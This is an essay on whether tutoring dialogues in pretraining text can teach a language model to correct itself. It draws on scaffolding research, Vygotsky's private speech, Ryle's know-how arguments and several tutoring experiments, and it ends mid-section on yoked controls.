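# Can tutoring dialogues in pretraining text substitute for lived scaffolding?

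## Scaffolding, private speech and what a language model reads

In developmental psychology, scaffolding is help that a more able person adjusts to what a learner can currently do and withdraws as the learner improves. For example, a father might turn a puzzle piece the right way round for a three-year-old, only tap the piece the next time, and give no help the time after that. Many psychologists think that children whom adults repeatedly guide and correct in this way learn to guide and correct themselves once the adults stop.

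Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly from text. That text includes many records of people helping other people learn, but the model was not the learner in any of them. It is unclear whether reading these records teaches a model to notice its own mistakes and change course, or only to describe and reproduce such episodes. The two are easy to confuse from the outside, because a model that has learned only the language of self-correction will still sound careful.

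### The block pyramid

*The role of tutoring in problem solving* (Wood, Bruner and Ross, 1976) introduced the word "scaffolding" into research with a study of 30 children aged three, four and five. An adult tutor helped each child fit 21 wooden blocks together into a pyramid. The tutor aimed to let the children work out as much as possible for themselves, offering only verbal help at first and stepping in further only when necessary. What the tutor did next depended on whether the child succeeded or failed. The puzzle suits a study of tutoring because its principle often becomes visible only when the pyramid is nearly finished. Until then, the tutor has to keep in mind both the correct construction and what the child currently believes it to be.

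Wood and his co-authors listed six functions of the tutor, which Rogoff (1990) later restated in *Apprenticeship in Thinking*. The tutor gets the child interested in the task, reduces the number of steps to what the child can manage, keeps the child working towards the goal, marks the differences between the child's work and a correct solution, controls frustration, and demonstrates an idealized version of the act. The education writer Carl Hendrick, in *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding*, counts three of the six as motivational and three as cognitive. Written records probably preserve the cognitive half much better, because they include marked errors but mostly omit gestures such as a well-timed smile.

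Two features separate scaffolding from help in general. The first is contingency, the dependence of the tutor's next move on what this learner has just done. Wood and two other colleagues turned it into a rule in 1978: more help after a failure, less after a success. (The rule itself is in some trouble, since Smit, de Kleijn, Wicherts and colleagues (2025), in *What it takes to tutor*, repeated the 1978 experiment and found no benefit from following it.)

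The other feature is fading, the gradual withdrawal of help, which hands responsibility to the learner. Pea (2004), in *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts*, traces the term to a 1989 paper by Collins, Brown and Newman, but argues that fading was part of scaffolding from the start. If the support is never withdrawn, Pea prefers to speak of "distributed intelligence", in which the person and the support do the job together and the person shouldn't get all the credit. Pea was writing about science-teaching software that prompted pupils through an inquiry without diagnosing what each pupil needed. The worry was that pupils who filled in the program's forms might be "parroting" scientific thinking, like Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up subtle cues from its owner. Pea considered it an empirical question whether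 the pupils had learned anything, to be tested by seeing if they still used the strategy after the software was removed.

### From two people to one

The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who died in 1934, gave an account of why help of this kind might change the learner permanently. Hendrick points out that the 1976 paper did not cite Vygotsky, though textbooks often present scaffolding as an application of his theory. But Bruner, as Pea notes, had written the introduction to the 1962 English translation of Vygotsky's *Thought and Language*, and he may well have carried the influence over. *The early history of the scaffolding metaphor* traces the image further back, to Vygotsky's notebooks and to his colleague Alexander Luria.

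Vygotsky's central claim is that "every function in the child's cultural development appears twice", first between people and then inside the child. He meant this to cover voluntary attention, logical memory and the formation of concepts. His example is pointing. A baby reaches for something too far away, and its fingers grasp at the air. The mother sees this and fetches the object, so the failed grasp works through her and has a meaning for her before it has one for the child. In time the child starts to direct the movement at her, and it shrinks from a grasp to a point.

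In the posthumously published chapter *Internalization of Higher Psychological Functions*, Vygotsky (1978) defines internalization as "the internal reconstruction of an external operation". The operation changes as it becomes internal, and it becomes part of a new system with its own laws. This takes a long time, and for many functions it never finishes, so people always rely on external signs for them.

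Vygotsky also warns that two learners can perform alike through quite different processes, which applies with some force to machines. A very young child remembers things directly, while a somewhat older child relies on external signs, such as reminders. In Vygotsky's view, a still older child has rebuilt these aids internally, and so only appears to be doing what the very young child did, but better. He wrote that only "the barest outline" of this rebuilding was known.

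His other famous idea, the zone of proximal development, is the distance between what a child can do alone and what the child can do with guidance from an adult or a more capable peer. In *Mind in Society*, Vygotsky (1978) imagines two ten-year-olds who can both, working alone, solve problems up to the level of an average eight-year-old. An experimenter then helps them by showing a method, asking leading questions or starting a solution for them to finish. With that help, one child reaches the twelve-year-old level and the other reaches the nine-year-old level. Their zones are therefore four years and one year, although an ordinary test would have rated them equal.

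Vygotsky thought that a child will do alone tomorrow what lies in the zone of proximal development today. He cites Dorothea McCarthy's finding that children of five to seven could do by themselves what children of three to five managed only under guidance or in groups. This is weaker support than he suggests, because the older children could have gained these abilities with age, without guidance. He also argues that children can learn by imitation only what is near their current level. A child who is stuck on an arithmetic problem may grasp the solution in an instant when the teacher works it on the blackboard, but the same child would learn nothing from higher mathematics, however often the child copied it. Vygotsky therefore thought that watching could help a child, depending on how close the child already was to understanding.

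### Talking to oneself

If regulation starts between two people and ends inside one, there should be a stage in between. Vygotsky believed this stage was private speech, which children address to themselves while working on something. He called it "egocentric speech", a term he took from the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget. His collaborator R. E. Levina set four- and five-year-olds practical problems such as getting a piece of candy out of a cupboard. One girl of four and a half, who had a stool and a stick, talked the whole time. She climbed on a second stool, reached, and said, "No, that doesn't get it. I could use the stick." Then she knocked the candy loose with the stick.

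She said that the stool wouldn't work, without anyone telling her, and then did something different. This is a small case of internalized regulation, which means checking and redirecting one's own activity without a tutor or a prompt. It is still only partly internal, since she did it out loud.

The surrounding observations fit the idea that such talk serves a purpose. Children talked more as the task got harder. When Levina tried to stop them from talking, she either failed or the child froze up. When the experimenter left the room or did not answer a request for help, children switched at once from asking the adult to talking to themselves. As children get older, the talk also starts to come before the action instead of after it. Small children name a drawing after they have finished it, and older ones announce what they are going to draw. Vygotsky describes the largest change as the moment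 when children turn their speech inward and appeal to themselves instead of to an adult.

Piaget disagreed with nearly all of this. He thought private speech was a by-product of young children's inability to take other points of view, and that it accompanied their activity without affecting it and died out as they became more social. Both men agreed that children do less of it as they approach school age. But Vygotsky (1934) replied in *Thinking and Speech* that between three and seven it also becomes less like ordinary conversation and harder for others to understand, which would be unexpected if it were just dying out. He argued that it continues silently, much as children go on counting in their heads after they stop using their fingers.

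To settle the matter, he placed children among others who were deaf or spoke a foreign language. This isolation should increase private speech if it came from a lack of social contact, but reduce it if it was a branch of social speech that had not yet fully split off. Private speech dropped sharply, which supported the second explanation.

The process ends in inner speech, which is silent and meant for no one else. Vygotsky thought that speech for oneself first changes in function and structure, and only then goes quiet. The review article *Inner Speech* contrasts this with the earlier view of the American behaviourist John B. Watson, who thought inner speech was ordinary speech that had faded to a whisper and then to silence.

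### How a language model learns

A language model has no such history. Given a stretch of text, it computes the probability that each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary comes next. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, repeats this across an enormous body of text. At each position, the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next a little more probable. If the model gave that token probability *p*, the penalty is −log *p*. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9 and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. The model receives no other instruction during pretraining, such as labels showing which sentences are true or which speaker in a dialogue it should imitate.

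Pretraining alone produces a base model, which continues the text it is given. Given a pupil's question, it may answer or it may write the next question on a worksheet, since both are plausible continuations.

Post-training turns a base model into something people can use by training it further on chosen examples of good replies, on preferences (someone, or another model, picks the better of two replies) or on rewards, as when a program checks whether an answer is right. A reasoning model has learned in post-training, usually with a large share of rewards for correct answers, to write out long working before it replies. That working often includes a line such as "Wait, that can't be right", followed by a fresh attempt. This looks much like what the girl with the stick did, but whether it serves the same purpose and how much of it the model had already learned in pretraining are separate questions.

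### Tutoring on the page

A tutoring transcript is text that records or invents a learner's attempts together with a tutor's guidance and correction. Common sources differ in what they preserve. On homework forums, a pupil posts a half-finished solution and somebody replies with a hint, but often the pupil never comes back to say what happened. Code review, in which programmers comment on each other's changes before accepting them, leaves an unusually complete record because the faulty version, the comment and the repaired version all survive. Textbook dialogues are tidier, since one author writes both parts. An old example is Plato's *Meno*, in which Socrates leads a boy through two wrong answers to a geometry problem. Developers now also use language models to write synthetic lessons in bulk, with invented pupils and mistakes.

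The following invented transcript will serve as a running example. A pupil writes "7 × 8 = 54". The tutor asks, "What is 7 × 7?" rather than giving the answer. The pupil writes "49". "So how much more do you need for 7 × 8?" asks the tutor. "One more 7," the pupil writes, "so 49 + 7 = 56. I had 54, that was wrong." The tutor then sets 6 × 9 and adds only, "Check it yourself this time." The pupil writes "54", works out 60 − 6, gets 54 again, and keeps the answer.

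This short dialogue shows most of what Wood and his colleagues described. The tutor reduces the problem to a fact the pupil already knows, and the question about 7 × 7 is contingent on this particular mistake. If the pupil had written 15, the sum of 7 and 8, a sensible tutor would have asked what the × sign means. By the last exchange, the help has faded to a reminder. But the pupil is the recipient of this help, which the tutor fitted to the pupil's own attempts. A model that reads these lines in pretraining is at best an observer, because the next line is "What is 7 × 7?" whatever the model would have answered to 7 × 8.

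### Three candidate answers

The most optimistic answer is that the text is enough. A model that reliably predicts the pupil's "56" has to do something like the pupil's arithmetic, and a model that predicts when pupils catch their own slips has to represent those slips. On this view, training on enough transcripts gives a model the ability to check for any error, including its own.

Or the model may learn from the text only how to describe tutoring. It could then write the tutor's part in the 7 × 8 lesson without mistakes and explain why starting from 7 × 7 helps, but still write 54 for 7 × 8 in the middle of a longer calculation and use it in later steps. Vygotsky's account tends to support this possibility, because he thought the inner function was rebuilt from an exchange the child took part in, and the model took part in none.

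The remaining answer is that tutoring text teaches the separate skills needed for self-correction, but other training must connect them. After pretraining, a model might be able to recognize a wrong product, fall back on a neighbouring multiplication fact, and write the kind of sentence that begins a check, but do none of this when the error is its own. Post-training, where the model's own attempts succeed or fail, would then teach it to apply these skills to its own work. If so, a fairly small amount of post-training should improve self-correction a great deal in a model that has read plenty of tutoring, and much less in one that has not.

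## Regulating oneself and describing regulation

Choosing between these answers requires a definition of internalized regulation that a good description of regulation is not enough to meet. The definition can start from the girl with the stick, who noticed a real problem unprompted and changed her method without an adult's guidance. If she had done something similar the next week with a ball stuck in a tree, few people would doubt that she could direct herself.

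These features give five criteria. A learner has internalized the regulation of an activity to the extent that the learner's corrections

- start without a cue from anyone else;
- respond to real errors, and leave correct work alone;
- change what the learner does next;
- continue when the tutor is absent;
- carry over to tasks that the tutoring did not cover.

A learner can fail any one of these and pass the others. Some pupils find every mistake when a worksheet tells them to check their answers but never check otherwise. Others check unprompted, but only while the teacher is in the room. A pupil may also recognize that a number is wrong, and say so, but use it anyway.

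The requirement about real errors needs more care, because doubting answers is easy. Suppose a pupil does 100 multiplications, gets 10 wrong, and then replaces all 100 answers. This removes every mistake, but also 90 correct answers. The relevant measure is the probability that the pupil changes a wrong answer minus the probability that the pupil changes a right one. Here both probabilities are 1, so the difference is zero. Checking a correct answer does no harm as long as the pupil keeps it. In the lesson on 7 × 8, the pupil's final check of 6 × 9 shows only that the pupil kept a correct answer, 54, when the tutor asked for a check.

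The ability to describe regulation is easier to define. A person or a model has it if they can answer questions about regulation, or write a convincing tutor or reflective pupil, whether or not they meet the five criteria in their own work. The girl with the stick probably lacked this ability. The two abilities can occur together, so a fluent description of self-correction is no evidence that the writer can't self-correct, but it is only weak evidence that they can.

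### Ryle's chess player

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave the best-known argument for distinguishing the ability to do something from the ability to describe it. In *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945), he attacked a doctrine he called intellectualism, which holds that acting intelligently means considering some truth about how to act and then applying it. He imagined a clever chess player who teaches a stupid opponent every rule, maxim and trick he can think of. The opponent can recite them all from memory, yet he may still play stupidly.

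An intellectualist could answer that the opponent doesn't really know the maxims, and that he would play well if he thought of the right one at the right moment. Ryle replied that a stupid player is unlikely to think of the right maxim when he needs it. Even if he does think of it by luck, he may not see that it fits the position, or how to apply it.

A regress argument underlies the example. Suppose that an act is intelligent only because the person first considered a suitable rule. People can also consider rules well or badly. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle asks why a hero about to rescue a drowning man doesn't think of a cooking recipe. If picking the relevant rule takes intelligence, the hero must first have considered how to pick rules, and before that how to consider picking them. This regress has no end, so he would never act. Since people do act intelligently, some intelligent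 acts must not require considering a rule first.

Ryle borrowed another version from Lewis Carroll. A pupil understands an argument's premises and its conclusion but can't see that the conclusion follows from the premises. The teacher adds the statement that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this statement and recites it with the rest, but still can't see that the conclusion follows. More statements of this kind will not help, because the pupil already has all the statements the argument needs.

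On this view, a model could absorb all the written advice about checking one's work and be no better off than the chess player. Ryle admitted that he often persuaded himself to smoke less while filling and lighting his pipe, and a model would likewise gain nothing by addressing the advice to itself.

Ryle contrasts skilled people with a clock that keeps good time and a circus seal that performs its tricks flawlessly. He holds that an intelligent agent has "to regulate one's actions and not merely to be well-regulated", which includes being ready to detect and correct lapses. *Self-Regulation and Knowledge How* (2016) reads him as setting two conditions for know-how: the person must reliably meet the standards of the activity and must also act responsibly in doing it. A low error rate therefore proves little about regulation. A model that never gets a product wrong may be reliable only in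 the way a good clock is, and testing whether it can catch its own mistakes requires finding some mistakes first.

Ryle also had a view of how people acquire know-how: "We can be instructed in truths, we can only be disciplined in methods." Discipline here means exercises, which a teacher corrects with criticism and inspires with examples. An army recruit who learns to read maps this way becomes "a judge of his own performance", which the seal never does. Pretraining is corrected practice in prediction rather than instruction in truths, so a model surely acquires know-how of some sort from it, even though the examples and criticism in transcripts concern somebody else's exercises. Ryle's distinction can't settle whether the model also learns to check its own sums.

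*Skill, Drill, and Intelligent Performance* (Bäckström and Gustafsson, 2017), which defends Ryle against recent critics, quotes his claim that a person uses the same knowledge to tie a clove hitch knot, correct their own mistakes, instruct pupils and criticize a pupil's clumsy movements. If so, a model that writes a good tutor's dialogue might already be using the know-how at issue. But in 1945 Ryle had also said that a man might know enough generalizations about driving to teach it well and still drive stupidly.

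I think the two remarks are compatible.

A teacher can recite general rules about knots without being able to tie one, but spotting a new mistake in a pupil's knot requires using what they know about knots. So a model that diagnoses new errors gives better evidence of know-how than one that only gives advice. People who can find such errors in others' work can usually find them in their own, but we can't assume in advance that the same is true of a language model.

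### If knowing how is knowing a fact

In 2001 the philosophers Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson revived the doctrine that Ryle had attacked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* explains that part of their case was grammatical. "Mary knows how to play the piano" has the same form as "Mary knows where her piano is", which requires Mary to know a fact that answers a question. By analogy, to know how to swim is to know, of some way *w*, that *w* is a way one could swim oneself. That isn't quite enough, because a non-swimmer could point at someone in the pool, say truthfully "that is a way I could swim", and still not know how to swim. Stanley and Williamson added that the person must think of *w* in a practical way, and critics have pressed them ever since to explain what that means.

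Stanley and Williamson (2017), in *Skill*, answer the regress by denying that using a fact requires a separate act of considering it. They quote Carl Ginet's example of a person who leaves a room by turning the knob and pushing the door, using the knowledge that this opens it without putting the thought into words. If knowledge can guide action directly, the regress does not arise. Bäckström and Gustafsson reply that Ryle had a wider target. In their reading, he rejected any account that treats intelligence as something added to behaviour that lacks it, whether or not the addition is a silent recital.

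Intellectualists hold that know-how is knowledge of facts, but they don't accept that reading is enough to acquire it. Stanley (2011), in *Know How*, argues that learning to swim is learning facts about swimming, but that a book can't always teach these facts because a description can't provide some ways of thinking about a thing. Stanley and Williamson imagine John, a neuroscientist paralysed from birth, who has learned everything in the books of a perfected neuroscience. He can grasp the further truths that let him ride a bicycle only after an operation allows him to move.

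On Stanley and Williamson's theory, a skill also takes more than stored facts. They define it as a disposition to form, at the time of acting, the knowledge that guides a particular act. A good conversationalist, for example, knows in the moment whether to speak or stop, without applying a formula. In the arithmetic example, someone who has only stored "7 × 8 = 56" and "always check your products" is not yet skilled, because skill also requires a disposition to recognize, partway through a calculation, that a particular 54 is wrong.

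Ryle would look for the same thing, so the two sides can agree on the test while disagreeing about what passing it consists in. Stanley and Williamson cite a definition by Peter Railton as one possible account of what it is for a norm to guide someone, and it comes close to the five criteria. Railton requires that a person be disposed to notice failures to comply, feel discomfort at them, and try to correct them, even when nobody will punish the lapse and it has no other consequences. The criteria here leave out discomfort because it is unclear what would count as discomfort in a machine.

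The bicycle is a poor analogy for a language model in one respect, because John could not practise balancing by reading, whereas a model trained on text does practise producing text. Books may therefore be able to teach a model to write out a calculation in a way that they can't teach a person to cycle.

### Four hard cases

A man who has memorized a tennis coaching manual can answer any question about what to do after serving into the net and still, like Ryle's chess player, fail to apply what he knows, repeating the same bad serve. Either he doesn't think of the advice on court without a prompt, or he thinks of it and his serve doesn't change. A coach would want to know which, because the remedies differ.

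An actor playing the tutor in the 7 × 8 lesson asks "What is 7 × 7?" every night. If the other actor misspeaks one night and gives a different wrong answer, the scripted question may no longer fit the mistake. An actor who improvises a question that does fit has really started to tutor, but this still shows only that the actor can correct someone else.

When an actor playing a pupil says "I had 54, that was wrong", he repairs nothing, because the 54 was in the script. Ryle describes a clown who trips and tumbles as clumsy people do, but on purpose and where the children can see. A model writing a reflective pupil may likewise produce 54 because a pupil would plausibly write it at that point, and then produce the correction that plausibly follows. On the page this looks exactly like a slip and a recovery. Evidence of regulation has to come from errors a model makes when the correct answer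 was the likely continuation or the one it had been trained to give, and even then an observer may find it hard to be sure.

A child who says "slow down" while rushing through a drawing has noticed something real, perhaps without any prompting, but if the hand moves as fast as before, the present definition counts this as description. If Vygotsky was right that such talk moves from after the action to before it, a child who now says the words too late to affect the action may be partway through that change. The criteria apply only to what the child can do today. They also allow for degrees. If the child rushes a little less when saying the words than when silent, the words are regulating the action slightly.

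The checklist is the most awkward case. A trainee pilot works down a written list before take-off, finds a loose fuel cap and tightens it. She does this without her instructor, but she checks the cap because it is on the list. Ryle thought that explicit rules belonged to this stage of learning and called them "banisters for toddlers". Pea would credit the check to the trainee and the list together.

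Using an aid shouldn't disqualify her, since Vygotsky thought that adults never stop relying on external signs. The deciding factor is who supplies the cue. If she fetches the list on her own initiative, she is using it as a tool in a check she started herself, whereas a supervisor who hands it to her before every flight has started the check for her. How she handles a fault that isn't on the list would show how far her own checking extends. Similarly, a developer who adds "check your work before answering" to a model's instructions has supplied the cue. Even if the model follows the instruction faultlessly and users are satisfied with the result, its behaviour without the instruction remains unknown.

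Requiring performance beyond the list raises the question of how far beyond. In a passage that Bäckström and Gustafsson quote, Ryle says that a child who can only recite the multiplication tables in order has not properly learned them. The child should also be able to say how many toes there are in a room with six people in it. Ryle describes learning as preparation for "variable calls within certain ranges". On this view, a pupil who catches slips in multiplication but misses them in spelling has still internalized something, over a narrower range.

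### When writing a correction is correcting

In each of these cases, the words are one thing and the serve, the drawing or the flight is another. A language model has no serve. This gives rise to a serious objection to the whole distinction, which runs as follows:

1. To regulate oneself is to redirect one's own activity.
2. A language model's activity is producing text.
3. Whatever the model has already written becomes part of the input from which it computes the next token.
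4. So a correction that the model writes is part of its activity and also an influence on the rest of it.
5. Therefore, for a language model, to write a correction is to correct itself, and a model that has learned from transcripts to write corrections has learned self-correction.

Ryle's work supports much of this. He insists that a boy who does his sums aloud or on paper may be reasoning just as carefully as one who does them silently. He would also have rejected the complaint that the model's words are hollow unless a hidden act of checking accompanies them. When people make the same demand of a clown, Ryle answers that the tumbling is itself the exercise of skill and that no second performance lies behind it.

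The philosopher Cameron Buckner is more sceptical. His draft essay *The Talking of the Bot with Itself* argues that models trained purely to predict text can mimic the verbal signs of a mental faculty without having it. Such a model may respond viciously to an insult, but its "anger" disappears if the insult is deleted from the prompt. Buckner had models like GPT-3, from 2020, in mind and allows that later ones may differ. He holds that inner speech in people coordinates other systems, such as attention and movement. A child learning to tie shoelaces, for example, recites a rhyme about rabbit ears to keep the steps in order. A pure language model has no hands for the rhyme to guide. A defender of the objection can reply that the model still has the rest of its text to guide, so the question is whether the correction actually guides that text.

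The third premise establishes only that a correction is available to the later computation, but the fourth assumes that the correction affects it. Suppose a model has to work out the price of seven boxes at £8 each plus £10 for delivery. It writes "7 × 8 = 54", then "Wait, 7 × 8 is 56", and then a total. If the total is £64, the model has described a correction but kept the error. If the total is £66, and would have been £64 without the second line, the correction changed the result. But the model might have reached £66 without that line by computing the total from the original numbers, in which case the correction made no difference to the total.

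An experimenter can distinguish the last two cases, which look the same to a reader, by deleting the correction in repeated trials and checking whether the total falls back to £64. The experimenter could also change the 56 to 57, though the result is harder to interpret. A total of £67 would show that the later text depends on the line. A total of £66 could mean that the model did not use the line, or that it detected the new mistake, which would be a good example of regulation.

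Even if a model's answer depends on the presence of a written correction, that isn't enough to show that the model is regulating itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case by Katherine Hawley in which Susie smokes to annoy Joe. Joe doesn't mind the smoke, but he can't stand the way she unconsciously taps on the cigarette packet. Susie therefore reliably annoys Joe without knowing how to annoy him. A written correction might help a model in a similarly indirect way, since any additional line gives the model more computation before it gives a total. If an irrelevant sentence of equal length worked just as well, the improvement wouldn't depend on what the correction said.

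The objection succeeds when the later text depends on what the correction says. Writing the correction is then correcting, just as doing sums on paper is calculating for the boy, and no hidden process is needed. The objection also succeeds when the text is itself the finished product and the model replaces a wrong sentence with a right one. It fails when the text continues as if the correction were not there, or when the mistake lies outside the text. If a model that can run commands on a computer deletes the wrong folder, writing "I should not have deleted that folder" does not restore it. To repair the mistake, the model has to write the command that brings the folder back.

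Even a successful case meets only one of the five criteria, which is that the correction changes what comes next. The user may have asked for the check. Or the model may have written "Wait" after a correct 56 and replaced it with 54, so that the later text depends on the correction and is worse as a result. The second half of the conclusion therefore doesn't follow. A model that has learned from transcripts to write corrections where pupils went wrong may not write them where it goes wrong itself.

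## What a child gains from being the one who is tutored

Children can also follow reasoning in someone else's work and then get it wrong in their own. In *The Why?*, Wood (2021) describes two six-year-olds playing shop with a ten-pence coin and some pennies. The girl knew she could start from the coin and count on, "10, 11, 12", up to the 15 pence they needed. She did this twice, and the boy said he agreed. On his own turn, with an eraser costing 18 pence, he counted the coin as one, ran out at 14 and concluded that they couldn't afford it. The girl picked up the coin, told him it was 10, and counted slowly to 18. The boy then counted correctly himself. The next day, working alone, he could do a variety of similar tasks.

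The third count was directed at him, though perhaps he only needed to see the counting a third time. It came right after his mistake, corrected it, and drew attention to the coin, which had misled him. It was then his turn to count, and the answer decided whether they could buy the eraser in their game.

### How much of this fits on a page

This transcript shows the whole correction, from the boy's wrong count to the girl's reply and the right count. But she is replying to his error, and a reader who would have made a different one gets no reply to it. This matters less to a reader of millions of transcripts, since some pupil will have made almost any common mistake. For people, there is some evidence that it helps to have made the mistake oneself. *Learning from human tutoring* (Chi, Siler and colleagues, 2001) cites a study of physics tutoring by Kurt VanLehn and others, in which students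 were more likely to learn a rule if they had made an error and recognized it.

Transcripts preserve the timing of help less well. Wood divides contingency into three kinds: how much help to give, what to work on next, and when to step in. A transcript usually shows the first two but rarely shows how long the tutor waited. Wood finds timing the hardest to get right. He used to think it was fairly simple, but now doubts that anyone can say in advance how long to let a particular learner struggle. Even a transcript that marked every pause would record help fitted to the original pupil, regardless of what the reader needed.

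A transcript can also show a tutor handing responsibility to the pupil, as the tutor's lines get shorter and the pupil does more, but it doesn't hand any to the reader. When the tutor in the 7 × 8 lesson writes "Check it yourself this time", a human reader might cover the next line and try 6 × 9. A model in pretraining can't choose to do that, and its task is to predict the next token from the first line to the last.

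Consequences are the hardest part of tutoring to put in writing. Wood recalls an experiment in which toddlers learned to press a lever to get a cookie out of a transparent tube. A text can describe that reward but can't give it to the reader. Pretraining does penalize a model, but for predicting the text badly, so a model that correctly predicts the boy's wrong count does well. The nearest machine counterpart is on-policy training, in which a model learns from its own attempts. The tutoring experiments below provide more evidence about contingency than about consequences. None of them varied how much was at stake for the child, so the importance of consequences is mostly a guess.

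### Testing the contingency rule

The rule that Wood, Heather Wood and David Middleton tested in 1978 uses five levels of help. The lowest is general encouragement, such as "You have a go". The next four, in order, are a specific suggestion, a suggestion with pointing, a choice between prepared options, and a demonstration. The tutor moves to a higher level after the child fails and a lower one after the child succeeds.

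An experiment used the block pyramid with 32 children, split into four groups of eight. The tutor taught one group contingently, one by demonstration alone, one by words alone, and one by switching between demonstration and words. When the children then worked on the puzzle by themselves, those who had received contingent teaching did far better. Hendrick gives the effect sizes as 3.25 to 5.69 standard deviations. These are very large effects for a short lesson with blocks, since men and women differ in average height by about two standard deviations.

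The 2025 replication, *What it takes to tutor*, randomly assigned 285 three-year-olds to the same four kinds of teaching. Several trained tutors worked in 26 locations, and the people who scored the recordings did not know which group a child was in. The groups did not differ in how much of the pyramid the children could build, how efficiently they built it or how independently they worked. The statistical analysis gave strong evidence of no difference, so the study was probably not just too small to detect one.

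The tutors also followed the rule about as often as before, 68.9% of the time compared with 70% in 1978. Hendrick reports that the three comparison groups performed much as they had in 1978 too. Only the original eight contingently taught children stand out, because they tried the task far more often than any group in the replication. With only eight children in a group, several unusually eager ones could easily have ended up together by chance.

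This is strong evidence against the rule, at least for three-year-olds with blocks. But the children in all four groups had a tutor teaching them in person, so it doesn't show that a child gains nothing from being tutored. In Utrecht University's *Different conclusions after replication of famous education research*, the lead author, Nienke Smit, also rejects the conclusion that scaffolding doesn't work at all. She suspects attention was part of the problem. The older three-year-olds did much better than the younger ones, and many children lost interest.

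Older children might therefore benefit more. Michael Pratt and Katherine Savoy-Levine tested the rule on long division in a study published in 1998. They randomly assigned 40 children in fourth and fifth grade to one of four kinds of tutoring or to a group that got none. One tutor gave consistently high support, consistently moderate support, support that followed the contingency rule, or support that started from the minimum at every step and rose until the child succeeded. The contingently tutored children did best, both on problems like those they had practised and on new ones, and they were still ahead a month later. Moderate support also helped at first, but its advantage disappeared within a week.

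These results come closer to the definition of internalized regulation than the pyramid results do, because the tutor was absent and some of the problems were new. The children who always started from minimal help also disliked the sessions more than those who got moderate or contingent help. But the forty children were split into five groups, so each group again had only about eight, and the experimenter who did all the tutoring knew which method each child was getting. I would give much more weight to the study of 285 three-year-olds, though ten-year-olds may differ.

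### Contingency in a classroom

Most children do not have a tutor to themselves. Van de Pol, Volman and colleagues (2015), in *The effects of scaffolding in the classroom*, tested contingent support with 30 teachers and 768 students aged 12 to 15 in Dutch pre-vocational schools. Students worked in groups of about four on a five-lesson project about the European Union. Seventeen teachers learned to find out what a group understood before helping it, and reviewed recordings of their own lessons with one of the researchers. The other 13 taught the project without this training.

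The researchers scored each teacher's remark, the student's answer and the teacher's next remark together. In one example, a teacher asks what "internal market" means and a student says that it has to do with the market on Sunday. The support is contingent if the teacher then asks whether the student can relate it to the European Union and trade, because this gives more help after a poor answer, but not if the teacher says "Okay, please continue working".

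The training raised the contingent share of the teachers' exchanges from 43% to 87%, while the untrained teachers' share went from 42% to 45%. But finding out what students understand takes time. Groups in the trained teachers' classes worked alone for over nine minutes on average before the teacher came to them, up from about five. In the other classes, the average stayed at about four minutes.

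Students learned during the project, but those with more contingent teachers did not learn more overall on either a multiple-choice test or a written task. A difference appeared on the multiple-choice test only after the researchers adjusted for how hard students said they had worked. Students improved more with highly contingent support when their groups worked alone for long stretches, and with less contingent support when the teacher came often. Frequent, less contingent help was also the only combination that increased students' effort. Van de Pol and colleagues suggest that constant reinforcement from a teacher keeps students working even if the help is poorly fitted.

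The adjusted result is weak because it only just reached statistical significance and did not appear on the written task. The researchers also measured contingency from only two conversations per teacher in each of the two lessons they compared. A more basic problem is that when a teacher clears up one student's confusion about the term "Sunday market", the help is contingent for that student but not necessarily for the other three at the table, who may have understood the term or misunderstood it differently. Those three are partly observing someone else's tutoring, so classroom research may underestimate what contingent help does for the student it is fitted to. Students did like contingent support better, regardless of how often they received it.

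### Tutors who stopped explaining

Chi and colleagues studied the question by taking away much of what tutors normally say. In their first study, 11 tutors each helped a different eighth grader through an 86-sentence text about the circulatory system. The tutors made 621 statements per session on average. More than half of these were explanations, many of which the students hadn't asked for.

A week later the same tutors each taught a new student. The researchers told them to hold back explanations and feedback and instead prompt the student with questions such as "Could you explain or put this in your own words?" Explanations fell from 327 per session to 7, and statements about whether answers were right fell from 94 to 44. The new students said almost twice as much as the earlier ones in sessions of the same length. Extended exchanges in which the tutor pursued one idea with hints and questions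 rose from 52 to 98 across the 11 sessions.

The students who got prompts learned about as much as those who got explanations. On questions that the text answered directly, the prompted students scored 65% and the others 64%. On the hardest questions, which applied the material to health, the scores were 41% and 31%, though with so few students the difference could be chance. Seven of the 11 finished with a correct picture of the double loop of blood circulation, compared with eight of 11 in the first study.

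The explanations did some good. On questions whose answers the tutors had given away to the first group, that group scored 75% of the available points, while the same tutors' prompted students scored 44%. The prompted students must have made up the difference on the other questions, where they worked out more for themselves.

So these students could do without the tutor's explanations, the part of tutoring that a transcript preserves best. They seem to have needed to produce answers of their own and have a tutor respond to them. But the researchers did not randomly assign students to the two studies, the tutors had a week's more experience in the second, and 11 students per study are too few to establish that two methods are equally good. Neither study had a group that read the text without a tutor. In an earlier experiment, Chi and others compared 14 students who were prompted while reading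 with 10 who read a nearly identical text twice, and the prompted students did better by 0.37 standard deviations. That is a plausible size for the benefit of having someone ask questions.

Prompting also had a drawback, since handing over responsibility works best for students who already have the skills to use it. The prompted students' performance depended heavily on their reading ability, with correlations between 0.65 and 0.86, whereas reading ability hardly mattered for students who heard explanations.

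In the first study, some students commented on their own understanding without being asked, as when a reader stops to say that a sentence makes no sense. How often they did this correlated at about 0.8 with their scores on the three harder categories of question, while their answers to a tutor's "Do you understand?" did not correlate with learning. This fits the requirement for self-regulation that learners should check their understanding without being prompted, although students who were already learning well may just have been more inclined to comment.

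### Feedback timed to another learner

In all these studies, contingent and non-contingent tutors also said different things, so if one group did better, the cause could have been what the tutors said rather than how well it fit the learner. Researchers can separate the two with a yoked control, in which one learner receives feedback timed to another learner's behaviour.

Suppose a baby babbles 4, 20 and 31 seconds into a session, and each time the mother answers "ba". A second mother says "ba" to her baby at those same times, whatever the baby is doing. Both babies hear the same sounds with the same timing, but only the first hears them as replies.

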